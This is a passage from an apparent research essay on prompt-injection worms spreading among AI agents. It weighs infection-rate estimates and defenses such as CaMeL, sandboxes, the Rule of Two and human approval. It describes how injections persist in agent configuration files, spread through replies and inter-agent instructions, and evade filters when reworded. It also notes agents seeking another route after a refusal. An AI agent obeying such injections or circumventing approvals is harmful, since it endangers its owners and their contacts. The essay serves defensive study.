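The 63% success rate favors the attacker because it allows up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. On the first attempt alone, the average over the five models was about 46%, which would give 2.3 new infections per cycle. But the 63% also leaves out carriers. About 73% of agents passed the injection on, so by that measure the projection is too low. Neither correction changes the outcome much. The larger uncertainty is how far success would drop outside the laboratory, which nobody has measured.

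The projection assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle, a number the researchers call conservative. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found an average of 4.2 connections per agent, but that is each agent's total in the network studied, not its number of contacts per cycle. The projection also doesn't define the length of a cycle, so its forecast that agents running Minimax-M2.5 would approach the settled level within seven or eight cycles could mean an afternoon or several months.

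The assumption of equal mixing probably matters more. In the projection, every contact is with an agent drawn at random from the whole population, so early in the outbreak an infected agent almost always meets someone new. A real mail agent keeps writing to the same people. If the manager's agent has five regular contacts and one of them infected it, it can infect at most four others, however many messages it sends. At 63% success, a single message to each would infect about 2.5 of them. Some of the four probably know each other and may already be infected. The reproduction number could still exceed one, but it would be far below 21.

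The supply of new contacts matters most when agents are hard to infect. Suppose an injection succeeded only 1.4% of the time, the rate that Anthropic measured for its protected browser agent. An infected agent that contacted five new agents per cycle would cause 0.07 new infections per cycle. That is above the 0.053 needed for an infection to spread when owners clear 5% of infections per cycle. In the model, the injection would spread slowly, because an average infection lasts about 20 cycles and reaches new agents in each one. If each agent had a small and stable set of contacts, the injection would run out of new agents to infect.

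The projection also assumes a constant success rate, although injections tend to weaken when agents have to write them out again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash by removing the attacker's server. The attack infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. The decline is steep, although some of these chains ended only because the simulation did.

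Even a moderate decline in success from hop to hop can end an outbreak. If success dropped by a quarter with each hop, the number of new infections per agent would fall from 3.15 to just below one by the fifth hop. If each agent also had only one cycle in which to spread the injection, the outbreak would end after about 80 infections. The decline would be much smaller for an injection in a skill or on a web page, and the success of some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' messages hardly declined.

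### Premise 4

Nobody has measured a reproduction number above one among agents in real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the best measurement so far, a range of 1.3 to 2.1, but its experiment favored the attack. The attacker's server restored the injection at every hop, all assistants in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers arranged the exchange of documents so that outbreaks would not die out trivially. The failed attempts that Papadopoulos and colleagues found on Moltbook probably had a reproduction number well below one.

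Premise 4 is therefore unproven and has weaker support than the first three. *AgentWorm*'s projection shows which quantities matter, but its 96% shouldn't be read as a forecast. Even if its assumptions are far off, each infected agent could still infect more than one other on average, since an agent with four new contacts needs a success rate of only a little over 25%. Premise 4 is most likely to become true among agents that run the same program on similar models, install skills from a common marketplace and have owners who seldom check them. It is less likely to be true of mail agents whose models reword what they pass on and whose users write to the same few people.

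## Isolating the part that reads untrusted messages

Good defenses could stop even an injection that spreads well. Premise 6 is that the older defenses work for agents with acceptable drawbacks. One of these defenses is parser isolation. A parser is code that turns incoming data, such as an image or a message, into a form a program can use. Engineers isolate it by putting it in a separate component that has few permissions and passes on only a restricted result. Apple did this for iPhone messages in 2020, and researchers have since built similar designs for agents. In tests, the best of these designs stop nearly all injections, but the agents also complete fewer tasks.

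### Why parsers were the weak point of phones

A phone has to decode a message before it can show its owner what has arrived. When someone sends a link through iMessage, for example, the receiving iPhone unpacks the page's title, description and preview image to build the notification. Anyone who knows the phone number can therefore try to exploit a flaw in the decoding code.

Such flaws were common because the formats are complicated and much of the code was in C and related languages, which don't prevent buffer overflows and similar memory errors. Errors of this kind were behind Stagefright and the WhatsApp attacks of 2019 and 2025.

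Before iOS 14, one iPhone process did most of the decoding of iMessages and also managed them afterwards. An attacker who took over the decoder therefore gained all of that process's access.

### What BlastDoor changed

In iOS 14, released in September 2020, Apple moved almost all parsing of untrusted iMessage data into a new process called BlastDoor. Groß, a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, spent about a week reverse engineering it.

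BlastDoor's sandbox blocks outgoing network connections, access to nearly all files and, in the version Groß examined, access to all hardware drivers. According to a comment in the sandbox's rules, the aim is to keep the process "as close to compute-only as possible". An attacker who took over only BlastDoor could run calculations but could not send the owner's photos anywhere.

Apple also wrote BlastDoor in Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors. But BlastDoor still passed some formats to older parsers written in C and Objective-C, so the protection was incomplete.

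After processing a message, BlastDoor returns a record with fixed fields, such as the time, the text and the message being answered. The other processes work from this record, so they don't have to decode the attacker's original data. They can also detect when a message has crashed BlastDoor, and iOS waits longer before each restart, which slows down an attacker who needs many attempts.

One of the fields contains the text exactly as the sender wrote it. That is harmless on a phone, because the other processes store and display the text without acting on its content. If an agent's isolated reader passed the same field to a model with tools, the attacker's instructions would reach that model.

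### How NSO got past it

BlastDoor seemed to work at first. In December 2020 The Citizen Lab reported on an iMessage exploit used against journalists and said it did not believe the exploit worked on iOS 14. By 2021 NSO had one that did work on iOS 14, known as FORCEDENTRY, which The Citizen Lab captured after an attack on a Saudi activist.

Beer and Groß found that FORCEDENTRY succeeded because a process outside BlastDoor opened the image. Apple wanted GIFs to loop forever, so this process prepared each GIF soon after it arrived. Its designers apparently meant it only to copy the file, but the function they used also decoded the image. The function ignored the file's name and guessed its format, which exposed more than 20 image decoders to strangers. Apple fixed the flaw on September 13, 2021, and a week later iOS 15 moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor.

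BLASTPASS, another NSO exploit, became public in September 2023. It arrived as an attachment for Apple's Wallet app with malicious images inside. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer examined samples and crash logs and found that BlastDoor had parsed the images and that the attackers' code had run inside it. This contradicted one early theory, that these images, too, had avoided BlastDoor. Logs from attempts made two months after Apple's patch pointed to a second route outside BlastDoor.

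The isolation covered BLASTPASS's main route but didn't stop the attack. BlastDoor contained a flawed image decoder, and its parser for Wallet attachments accepted malformed files that Apple's ordinary parser rejected. The attackers still had to escape the sandbox, and Beer thinks they did so with an encrypted part of the exploit that nobody has recovered. By then the sandbox rules allowed contact with some graphics drivers, although Groß had found in 2021 that they blocked all drivers.

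Beer concludes that isolating processes makes an exploit chain longer but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of code a stranger can reach. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple introduced with iOS 16 in 2022, does reduce it. It blocks most types of message attachment other than certain images, video and audio, and turns off link previews. The Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode blocked BLASTPASS and that Apple's engineers had confirmed this. The owner loses some convenience, and Apple recommends the setting only to the few people likely to be targets of such spyware.

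An agent can also read fewer messages, but if the office manager's agent ignored mail from unknown senders, it would miss inquiries from new customers. Ignoring unknown senders would also do little against a worm, which arrives from the infected agents of people the manager already knows.

### A reader without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent between two models. The privileged model has the tools and never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them. If the manager asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

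1. The controller gives the manager's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under a label such as "email 1", and tells the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of email 1, and the controller has the quarantined model write one.
4. The controller stores the result as "summary 1", again without showing it to the privileged model.
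5. The privileged model asks the controller to display summary 1, and the manager reads it.

An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it can't make the system send or delete anything. Willison lets a result reach the privileged model directly only if ordinary software can check it, as it can with a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's output can still deceive the user, for example with a request to paste private data into a website.

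In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out another weakness in the design. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send a seating plan to the caterer, whose address is in some shared meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model look up the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the steps the manager wanted but sends the seating plan to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as the difference between control flow, the sequence of actions, and data flow, the values those actions use. The two-model design protects only the control flow.

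### CaMeL

The same researchers built a system called CaMeL to protect both. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. Before the system reads any outside text, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program for the seating plan would open the notes, have the quarantined model extract an address, fetch the plan and send it.

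A custom interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies. One policy might allow mail only to addresses from a trusted source. The caterer's address came from notes that other people can edit, so CaMeL would stop and ask the manager to approve it.

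Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. If they are too strict, the manager gets so many approval requests that clicking "yes" becomes a habit.

CaMeL was originally tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, Slack, banking and travel accounts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the results as stopping nearly all attacks while completing about as many tasks as before. Later tests in *SecureClaw* (2026) confirmed the protection but not the task completion. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while the researchers' own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL for their test, so 29 may be too low.

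In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in a comparison with no such favorite at the top. They tested ten defenses against an automated attacker that revises its injection after seeing whether the last one worked. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker much against CaMeL, because CaMeL doesn't try to recognize injections.

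### Where the lost tasks go

CaMeL fails at tasks mainly because it has to commit to a plan before it has read anything (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected answer in a file can decide to look somewhere else, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already covers that case.

Stronger models lose less under CaMeL because they write better programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures cover only the loss from fixing the plan in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks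 CaMeL completed. The full loss is therefore probably well above 13 points, even with a strong model.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. CaMeL could miss that a value depended on secret data if the program had never copied the data directly. The code that retried failed programs ran outside the tracked part, so repeated retries could leak a secret a little at a time. As with Apple's GIF handling, the protection was sound where it applied, but some of the processing happened outside it. The researchers' own system, LLMbda, has computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such gaps. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

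Another successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The basic version had a token overhead of 1.88 times, and adding a check that compared two models' readings of the screen raised this to 6.57 times. Fake cookie banners still got past the defenses, because an agent that clicks on things has to rely on some of what the screen shows.

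Evidence about deployment is more limited. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes how to adapt the system for companies but does not describe a company using it. Google said in December 2025 that Chrome's browsing agent has a second model check each planned action without seeing unfiltered web content, an idea partly inspired by the two-model design and CaMeL. The model that plans the actions still reads the page, so only the checking model is isolated.

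### From one isolated agent to the next

Isolating each agent doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent had a second agent fetch information about job applicants from a database, then summarized it and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents correctly treated an injection in the database as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and added emailing an outsider to its plan.

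The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, much as Signaling System 7 did for telephone switches. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent had all crossed from one agent to another in the way just described. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

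Multi-CaMeL works when one agent directs the others and the same interpreter controls them all. Two companies that exchange mail don't share an interpreter, and CaMeL's tags don't travel with a message. The missing tags hardly matter if the recipient's agent also runs CaMeL, because it treats all incoming mail as untrusted. They are a danger to recipients whose agents have no isolation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a quarantined model drafts a reply, the draft can contain further injections aimed at the user's coworkers.

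An isolated mail agent can therefore pass on a worm, so owners who install isolation to protect themselves don't necessarily protect their contacts. Isolation should still slow a worm down. When the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a step that sends mail, so it can spread only in mail the user asked for, much of which goes back to whoever sent the injection. But if the agent takes a recipient's address from outside text, as in the seating-plan example, the injection may be able to change the address unless a policy checks it.

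### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be made reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways of doing this, including the two-model design and CaMeL, which is an example of "code, then execute":

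| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What outside text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
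| Two models | The model with tools never sees outside text | The values the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its whole plan as a program | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer, if the results contain outside text |

The action selector is the safest pattern and the least useful, because it can't respond to anything it finds. The last pattern is mainly for chatbots whose own users may be hostile or may have pasted in something they didn't understand.

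### Does isolation carry over?

The argument that what worked for phones will work for agents has four premises of its own:

1. All untrusted input goes through the isolated component.
2. That component can do its job with few powers.
3. What it passes on cannot redirect the rest of the system.
4. What it passes on is enough for the task.

Agents can probably meet the first condition more easily than phones can. A phone has many programs that might open a file, as FORCEDENTRY showed, while everything an agent's model reads enters its context through the harness. But the harness also loads memory files, calendars and old messages, and developers have to remember that strangers may have written parts of these too.

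The part of an agent that reads untrusted messages can be isolated more fully than BlastDoor was, because summarizing an email takes no tools. BlastDoor needed some contact with the rest of the phone, which the attackers behind BLASTPASS were able to use. A quarantined model can affect the rest of the system only through its output, as long as the software running it has no ordinary flaws.

The third premise is harder to apply to agents. A strict parser can reject an image that breaks the rules of its file format, and Beer recommends stricter checks of this kind in response to BLASTPASS. Free text has no grammar that separates information from instructions, so "Please send the menu to all guests" is well-formed whether the manager or an attacker wrote it.

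Filters that try to tell the difference do worst when the user leaves the choice of action to the text. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, their attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user gives. They succeeded 54% of the time when the request was open-ended, such as doing everything on a to-do list from a web page, where an injected instruction looks like any other item.

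But isolation doesn't require a grammar for the input if the output has one. The quarantined model can read any text, as long as it has to answer with a typed result, meaning a value of a kind fixed in advance. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and choices from a list written by the developer. An ordinary program can check that an answer has the right type, and an answer such as the number 14 can't contain an instruction to forward someone's mail. A free-text summary doesn't give this protection, because the quarantined model could copy the injection into it.

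Typed results can still carry an attack. A long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. An attacker who can't give the agent a new instruction may also cause the quarantined model to report a wrong price or date. The damage is then limited to what the agent does with the wrong value, which might be small for a catering order and large for a bank transfer. A wrong value doesn't cause a crash, as a failed exploit against BlastDoor might, so nobody gets a warning.

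### Two office tasks

This leaves the fourth premise. Defenders of isolation can reply that many tasks need only typed results. For example, if the manager wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, a quarantined model can answer yes or no to whether each file is an invoice. The worst outcome from a malicious file is that it is wrongly included, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

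Arranging a meeting is a harder test because the agent has to negotiate. Jacob and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on 100 pairs of simulated people with full calendars. The quarantined model read the other person's emails and returned only a list of time slots. The privileged model compared these with the user's calendar and either proposed other times or booked the meeting. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent arranged 90% of meetings but leaked private calendar entries in 63% of the conversations with an attacker. The protected agent arranged 91% and leaked nothing.

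Isolation had no measurable downside for scheduling. The protected agent copies a description of the meeting into the calendar without showing it to the privileged model, and the developer has to keep that description hidden from the privileged model whenever the agent opens the calendar again. Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini through text in calendar invitations.

Suppose the caterer writes to ask what the guests thought of last year's food, and the manager tells the agent to answer from old emails. The caterer's message then determines what the agent has to look up. A developer could write a fixed search and reply for each common type of question, such as those about dates, prices or numbers of guests, and have the quarantined model sort messages into these types. That would cover routine questions, but probably not the one about last year's food.

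The alternative is to let a quarantined model read the question and the old emails and draft the answer. The model can't call any tools, but it has the attacker's text and the manager's private mail in the same context, and its draft goes back to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the model could hide private information in the reply, where even a careful person might miss it. CaMeL's policies could block the reply because it contains private data, but the manager asked the agent to send that data.

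Nobody seems to have measured how much isolation reduces an agent's usefulness on mail of this kind. The nearest result comes from software, where Jacob and colleagues had an agent fix bugs using only typed facts from each bug report, such as the kind of error and the lines of code involved. The attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs that GPT-5.2 fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the reports contained explanations that didn't fit into the types. Finding types that worked even that well took much trial and error.

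Premise 6 therefore holds for isolation when the agent schedules, sorts or files, but it is doubtful when the agent handles correspondence. A company could use isolated agents for the first three tasks and have a person read every reply to correspondence, but answering mail is much of what people want an agent for.

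## Limiting what a compromised program or agent can do

Owners who don't isolate the part of an agent that reads the mail have to expect some injections to succeed, so they need limits on what a redirected agent can do. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network connections and functions a program can reach. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires.

Parser isolation is meant to keep hostile input away from the powerful parts of a system, while sandboxing and least privilege limit what an attack can reach after it succeeds. Apple combined these defenses in BlastDoor, but an agent can have a sandbox without parser isolation. Its model may read a hostile message, follow the hidden instruction and try to delete the manager's files, but it will fail if those files are outside the sandbox.

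### Android after Stagefright

The Stagefright flaws of 2015 were serious partly because of where the flawed code ran. On Android phones at the time, a single process called mediaserver handled most sound, picture and video processing. It had access to the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet, so an attacker who took over the video decoder gained the same access. *Hardening the media stack* (Austin and Vander Stoep, 2016) points out that decoding a video requires almost none of these permissions.

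Google therefore divided mediaserver into several processes in Android N, released in 2016. Only one of them could use the camera, for example, and the decoders ran in sandboxes with few or no permissions. A Stagefright attack on the new version would not have given the attacker access to the camera, the microphone, the owner's photos or the internet. To gain more access, the attacker would have needed another flaw, such as one in the kernel (the core of the operating system). Google also restricted which kernel functions the decoders could use.

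The decoders still had many flaws. Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019) report that about 80% of the serious flaws in Android's media components in 2018 were in software codecs, the code that decodes particular formats. Google moved the codecs into a tighter sandbox in Android Q, which lowered the official severity of any flaw in them. That rating is Google's judgment of what an attacker could achieve, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Google had also added checks for the arithmetic errors behind most of the Stagefright flaws, so any decline in attacks would be hard to credit to the sandboxes alone. But the sandboxes didn't remove anything that owners used, and Vander Stoep and Zhang report no loss of performance.

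### Outlook after ILOVEYOU

Android's decoders had permissions they didn't need, but mail worms used Microsoft Outlook features that people wanted, such as opening attachments and letting other programs send mail.

After Melissa and another worm in 1999, Microsoft added a warning to Outlook that appeared when someone opened a risky attachment. In Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1*, a tester on the Outlook team describes saving every copy of ILOVEYOU that arrived from colleagues when the worm reached Microsoft's offices, and checking which version of Outlook had sent it. Many of the senders had the version with the warning.

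On May 15, eleven days after ILOVEYOU appeared, Microsoft (2000) announced a new update that removed features. It blocked attachments that could run as programs and displayed a confirmation prompt whenever another program tried to read the address book or send mail. According to Microsoft's *OL2000*, a support article for developers, the "Yes" button for sending stayed inactive for five seconds. Even if someone approved every message, a worm could send no more than about twelve a minute this way.

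The update was unpopular. It broke some add-ons, and a program that synchronized a handheld organizer now needed the user's permission to access the address book, which the user could grant for ten minutes at most. ITPro Today's *The Trouble with SP2 for Microsoft Office 2000* objected that the update couldn't distinguish good programs from bad ones. An early test version gave administrators too little control over the restrictions, and Microsoft changed it after a backlash. The Microsoft tester recalls that almost everyone hated the update at first, but a few years later it was hard to imagine a customer without some form of attachment blocking.

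The questions protected users less well than the blocked attachments because they relied on the user's judgment. Two teachers at the US Air Force Academy warned that users would mostly click "Yes" by reflex, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Air Force Paper Details Vulnerabilities in Patched Outlook* (2001). Worm writers also avoided the questions by giving worms their own mail-sending program. Most later mass-mailing worms had one, according to *Addressing SMTP-based Mass-Mailing Activity Within Enterprise Networks* by Whyte, van Oorschot and Kranakis. One of these worms, MyDoom, produced one in every twelve emails on the internet at its peak.

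The Outlook update closed the route ILOVEYOU had used, but mail worms continued because the update restricted only what programs could do through Outlook. A worm already running on the computer could still connect directly to a mail server. A limit on a compromised program has to cover every route to whatever the limit protects.

### Blocked commands and disposable containers

Limits on agents can have the same kinds of gaps. OpenClaw includes optional controls that work outside the model, so no prompt can persuade the agent to ignore them. *AgentWorm* tested two of these controls on four of its five models.

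One control restricts shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Owners can disable the shell or allow only the commands on a list. The researchers' list had six commands, all of which only display information. The other control runs all of the agent's tools in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. The computer discards the container when the session ends.

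| Control | Injection stayed in the configuration file | Harmful action ran | Agent passed the injection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Container | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*AgentWorm* counts an attack as successful only if it completes all three steps, and by that measure the command restrictions stopped every attack. But most of the agents still acted as carriers, storing the injection and passing it on.

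OpenClaw writes files through a function separate from the shell, so the command restrictions didn't stop an agent from editing its own configuration. No harmful action succeeded, but all three that the researchers tried needed the shell. They warn that the restrictions wouldn't block a harmful action that didn't need it.

Each model faced each combination of delivery route and harmful action only five times, for a total of 180 trials per setting. That is enough to show that most agents remained carriers, but the drops from 79% to 75% and from 76% to 70% could easily be chance. Taken alone, even 180 failed attacks in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%.

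The main reason to expect the container to work is its design. An infected agent in a container edits a copy of its configuration file, and the copy disappears with the container. The next session loads the original file, which the injection never changed. This protection doesn't depend on whether the injection fools the model, so the researchers needed only a few trials to check that the mechanism worked.

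*AgentWorm*'s injection stored itself in a file that the container protected, but an injection in a mailbox, as in Morris II, or in a shared document would remain after the computer discarded the container. An owner who lets the container save changes to the agent's real files, so that the agent can remember things, may also save the injection.

The container also doesn't prevent an agent from passing on an injection during the session in which the agent reads it. *AgentWorm* tested for spread by making an ordinary request in a new chat, and by then an agent with a container had already lost the injection. The zero in the last column therefore shows only that the agents didn't become lasting carriers.

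### What owners switch on

Hardly anyone seems to use the container. In April 2026, *AgentWorm* collected 104 public OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub and kept 82 after removing duplicates and files its software couldn't parse. None enabled the container, and only three restricted commands.

Still, 51 of the files required a login from anyone connecting to the agent, so many owners had thought about security. A login keeps strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but it doesn't stop the agent from following orders in text it reads while working for its owner.

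Published settings files may not be typical of OpenClaw installations. About half of the files collected were templates, only 14 came from active deployments, and careful owners may be less likely to publish their settings. The survey is good evidence that people copy insecure settings from each other, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many running agents lack a container.

Inconvenience is a likely reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent that installs software, fetches web pages and edits its owner's documents needs many exceptions, and each exception weakens the sandbox.

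### Spreading with ordinary permissions

Even a perfectly configured sandbox can't stop a compromised agent from misusing the permissions it needs for its job. On a phone, an attacker who takes over a video decoder still has to escape its sandbox to contact anyone, because decoding video doesn't require sending anything. A mail agent, however, has to be able to send mail. An attacker whose injection gets the agent to write to the manager's contacts doesn't need to escape the sandbox, because the manager deliberately gave the agent that permission.

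Zha and Wang changed the permissions of one agent program to see which parts of their attack would survive:

| Agent could write files | Agent could send messages | Injection persisted | Injection spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |

Zha and Wang give no trial counts, but their results are what one would expect from the design. An agent that can't write files doesn't retain the injection after the session, but can forward it before the session ends. Only the agent that lacked both permissions was safe in both respects, and they note that it couldn't do its normal work.

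Least privilege is still worthwhile, because an injection does less damage in an agent that can't delete files or make payments. But an agent whose purpose is to send messages must keep the permission to send them. Designers have therefore tried restricting which permissions an agent may combine, whom it may contact and what it may do after reading outside text.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of permissions. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in one session:

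- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's main example is an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal mail. The owner could block the theft at any of three points by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, giving it no private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

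The rule is much weaker against a worm, because copying an injection doesn't require private data. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can send its own satisfies the rule if it has no access to private data, but it could still spread a worm. It wouldn't need an address book, because it could reply to the messages it receives. The 1999 worm Explore.Zip spread this way, by replying to messages already in its victims' inboxes.

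Limiting the agent to trusted contacts doesn't solve this either. A worm that arrived from one of the manager's contacts could still spread to the others, although it would reach fewer agents than without the limit.

Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defense. It lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't address, and it also recommends least privilege. It concedes that the rule is a poor fit for agents that work in the background, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. The office manager's agent, which goes through the inbox at six every morning, is one of these.

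### Limits that depend on the task

Permission to use a tool is usually broader than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be able to pay for the renewal within its spending limit, but nobody asked it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends granting permissions for one task at a time and requiring a separate decision for anything beyond it.

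OpenAI also recommends placing each limit close to the thing it protects. For example, a payment system should enforce the spending cap, and network controls should block unapproved destinations. For the manager's agent, a program outside the model could allow replies only to people already in the conversation. An injection could then not send the manager's mail to an arbitrary address. But the mail could still reach an attacker who had started the conversation, and a worm could spread through the permitted replies. Lists of approved destinations can also have gaps, as the SalesBleed flaws showed.

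Zha and Wang developed a more thorough defense by looking at the order of events in their worm. An agent saved outside text in a file, later loaded the file into its context, and then did something risky, such as messaging another agent. Each of these steps is normal, so blocking any of them everywhere would interfere with ordinary work. Their defense interrupts the sequence in different places, depending on the kind of file:

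- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and rules. Only an administrator can, through a separate, signed update.
- The harness keeps track of other files that outside text may have influenced. It doesn't load them into the context of a model that still has risky permissions.
- New notes for the agent's long-term memory go into a waiting area. Ordinary software moves a note into memory only if it has a fixed format and an approved source.
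- After reading outside text, the agent may still summarize or classify it, but can't take risky actions without approval.

Write protection for the configuration file would have stopped *AgentWorm*'s injection from storing itself there. But it would also stop the agent from adjusting its own instructions when its owner asks, an ability OpenClaw users value. The rule about memory has a similar drawback, since many useful notes don't fit a fixed format.

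Zha and Wang proved that their defense prevents a worm from completing its cycle, provided that the harness controls every relevant read and action, keeps accurate labels on files and never lets the model remove them. But the proof is this strong partly because the defense treats so much as risky, including sending email. Under the strict version, the manager's agent could read the caterer's message but not answer it. Zha and Wang also allow a person to approve the reply, but the protection then depends on that person's judgment.

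They tested the defense on one of their three agent programs and report that it stopped all their attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They give no figures for completed tasks or delays, so it is unclear how much the defense would hinder an agent that mostly answers strangers.

### Asking a person to approve

When an agent needs a permission that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled it, developers usually fall back on human approval. But people who have to approve many actions soon stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

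Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 is more informative. Hyrax, a software company, reports that human testers in that test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 937, or 89%, and did equally well throughout.

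If people caught infected messages as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, approval would only lower a reproduction number of 2 to about 1.7. Catching 89% of the messages would lower it to about 0.2, and the outbreak would die out. Both numbers are only illustrations, because people may notice an odd paragraph in their own mail more easily than a dangerous command, and attackers can reword an injection until a classifier misses it, as the tests of PIGuard showed.

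Approval also fails when people turn it off or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had enabled automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The reports concern damage by agents rather than by worms, but an attacker would benefit from the same problems.

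*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. It also points out that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. The user then has to refuse again, and may not realize that the new request has the same purpose.

Experienced users may be supervising agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. This might work well for a programmer who is watching the agent, but an agent running unattended at six in the morning has nobody to interrupt it.

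Asking users fewer, clearer questions would probably help. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some users who rejected a plan must have just wanted a different one, but they had evidently read it. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers an action's effect and destination, not just the name of the service involved.

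A worm can spread even when an agent clearly asks for approval before sending a message. Suppose the manager's agent asks whether it may send a polite, accurate reply to a supplier. The injection may be in the quoted message underneath, which hardly anyone rereads before sending. To catch it, the manager would have to check the entire text of every reply.

### How much inconvenience people accept

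*AgentWorm* recommends that agent programs come with the container switched on, so that owners would have to choose the less safe setting. Outlook's history gives this idea some support, since later versions blocked risky attachments by default and people who had complained about the restriction got used to it.

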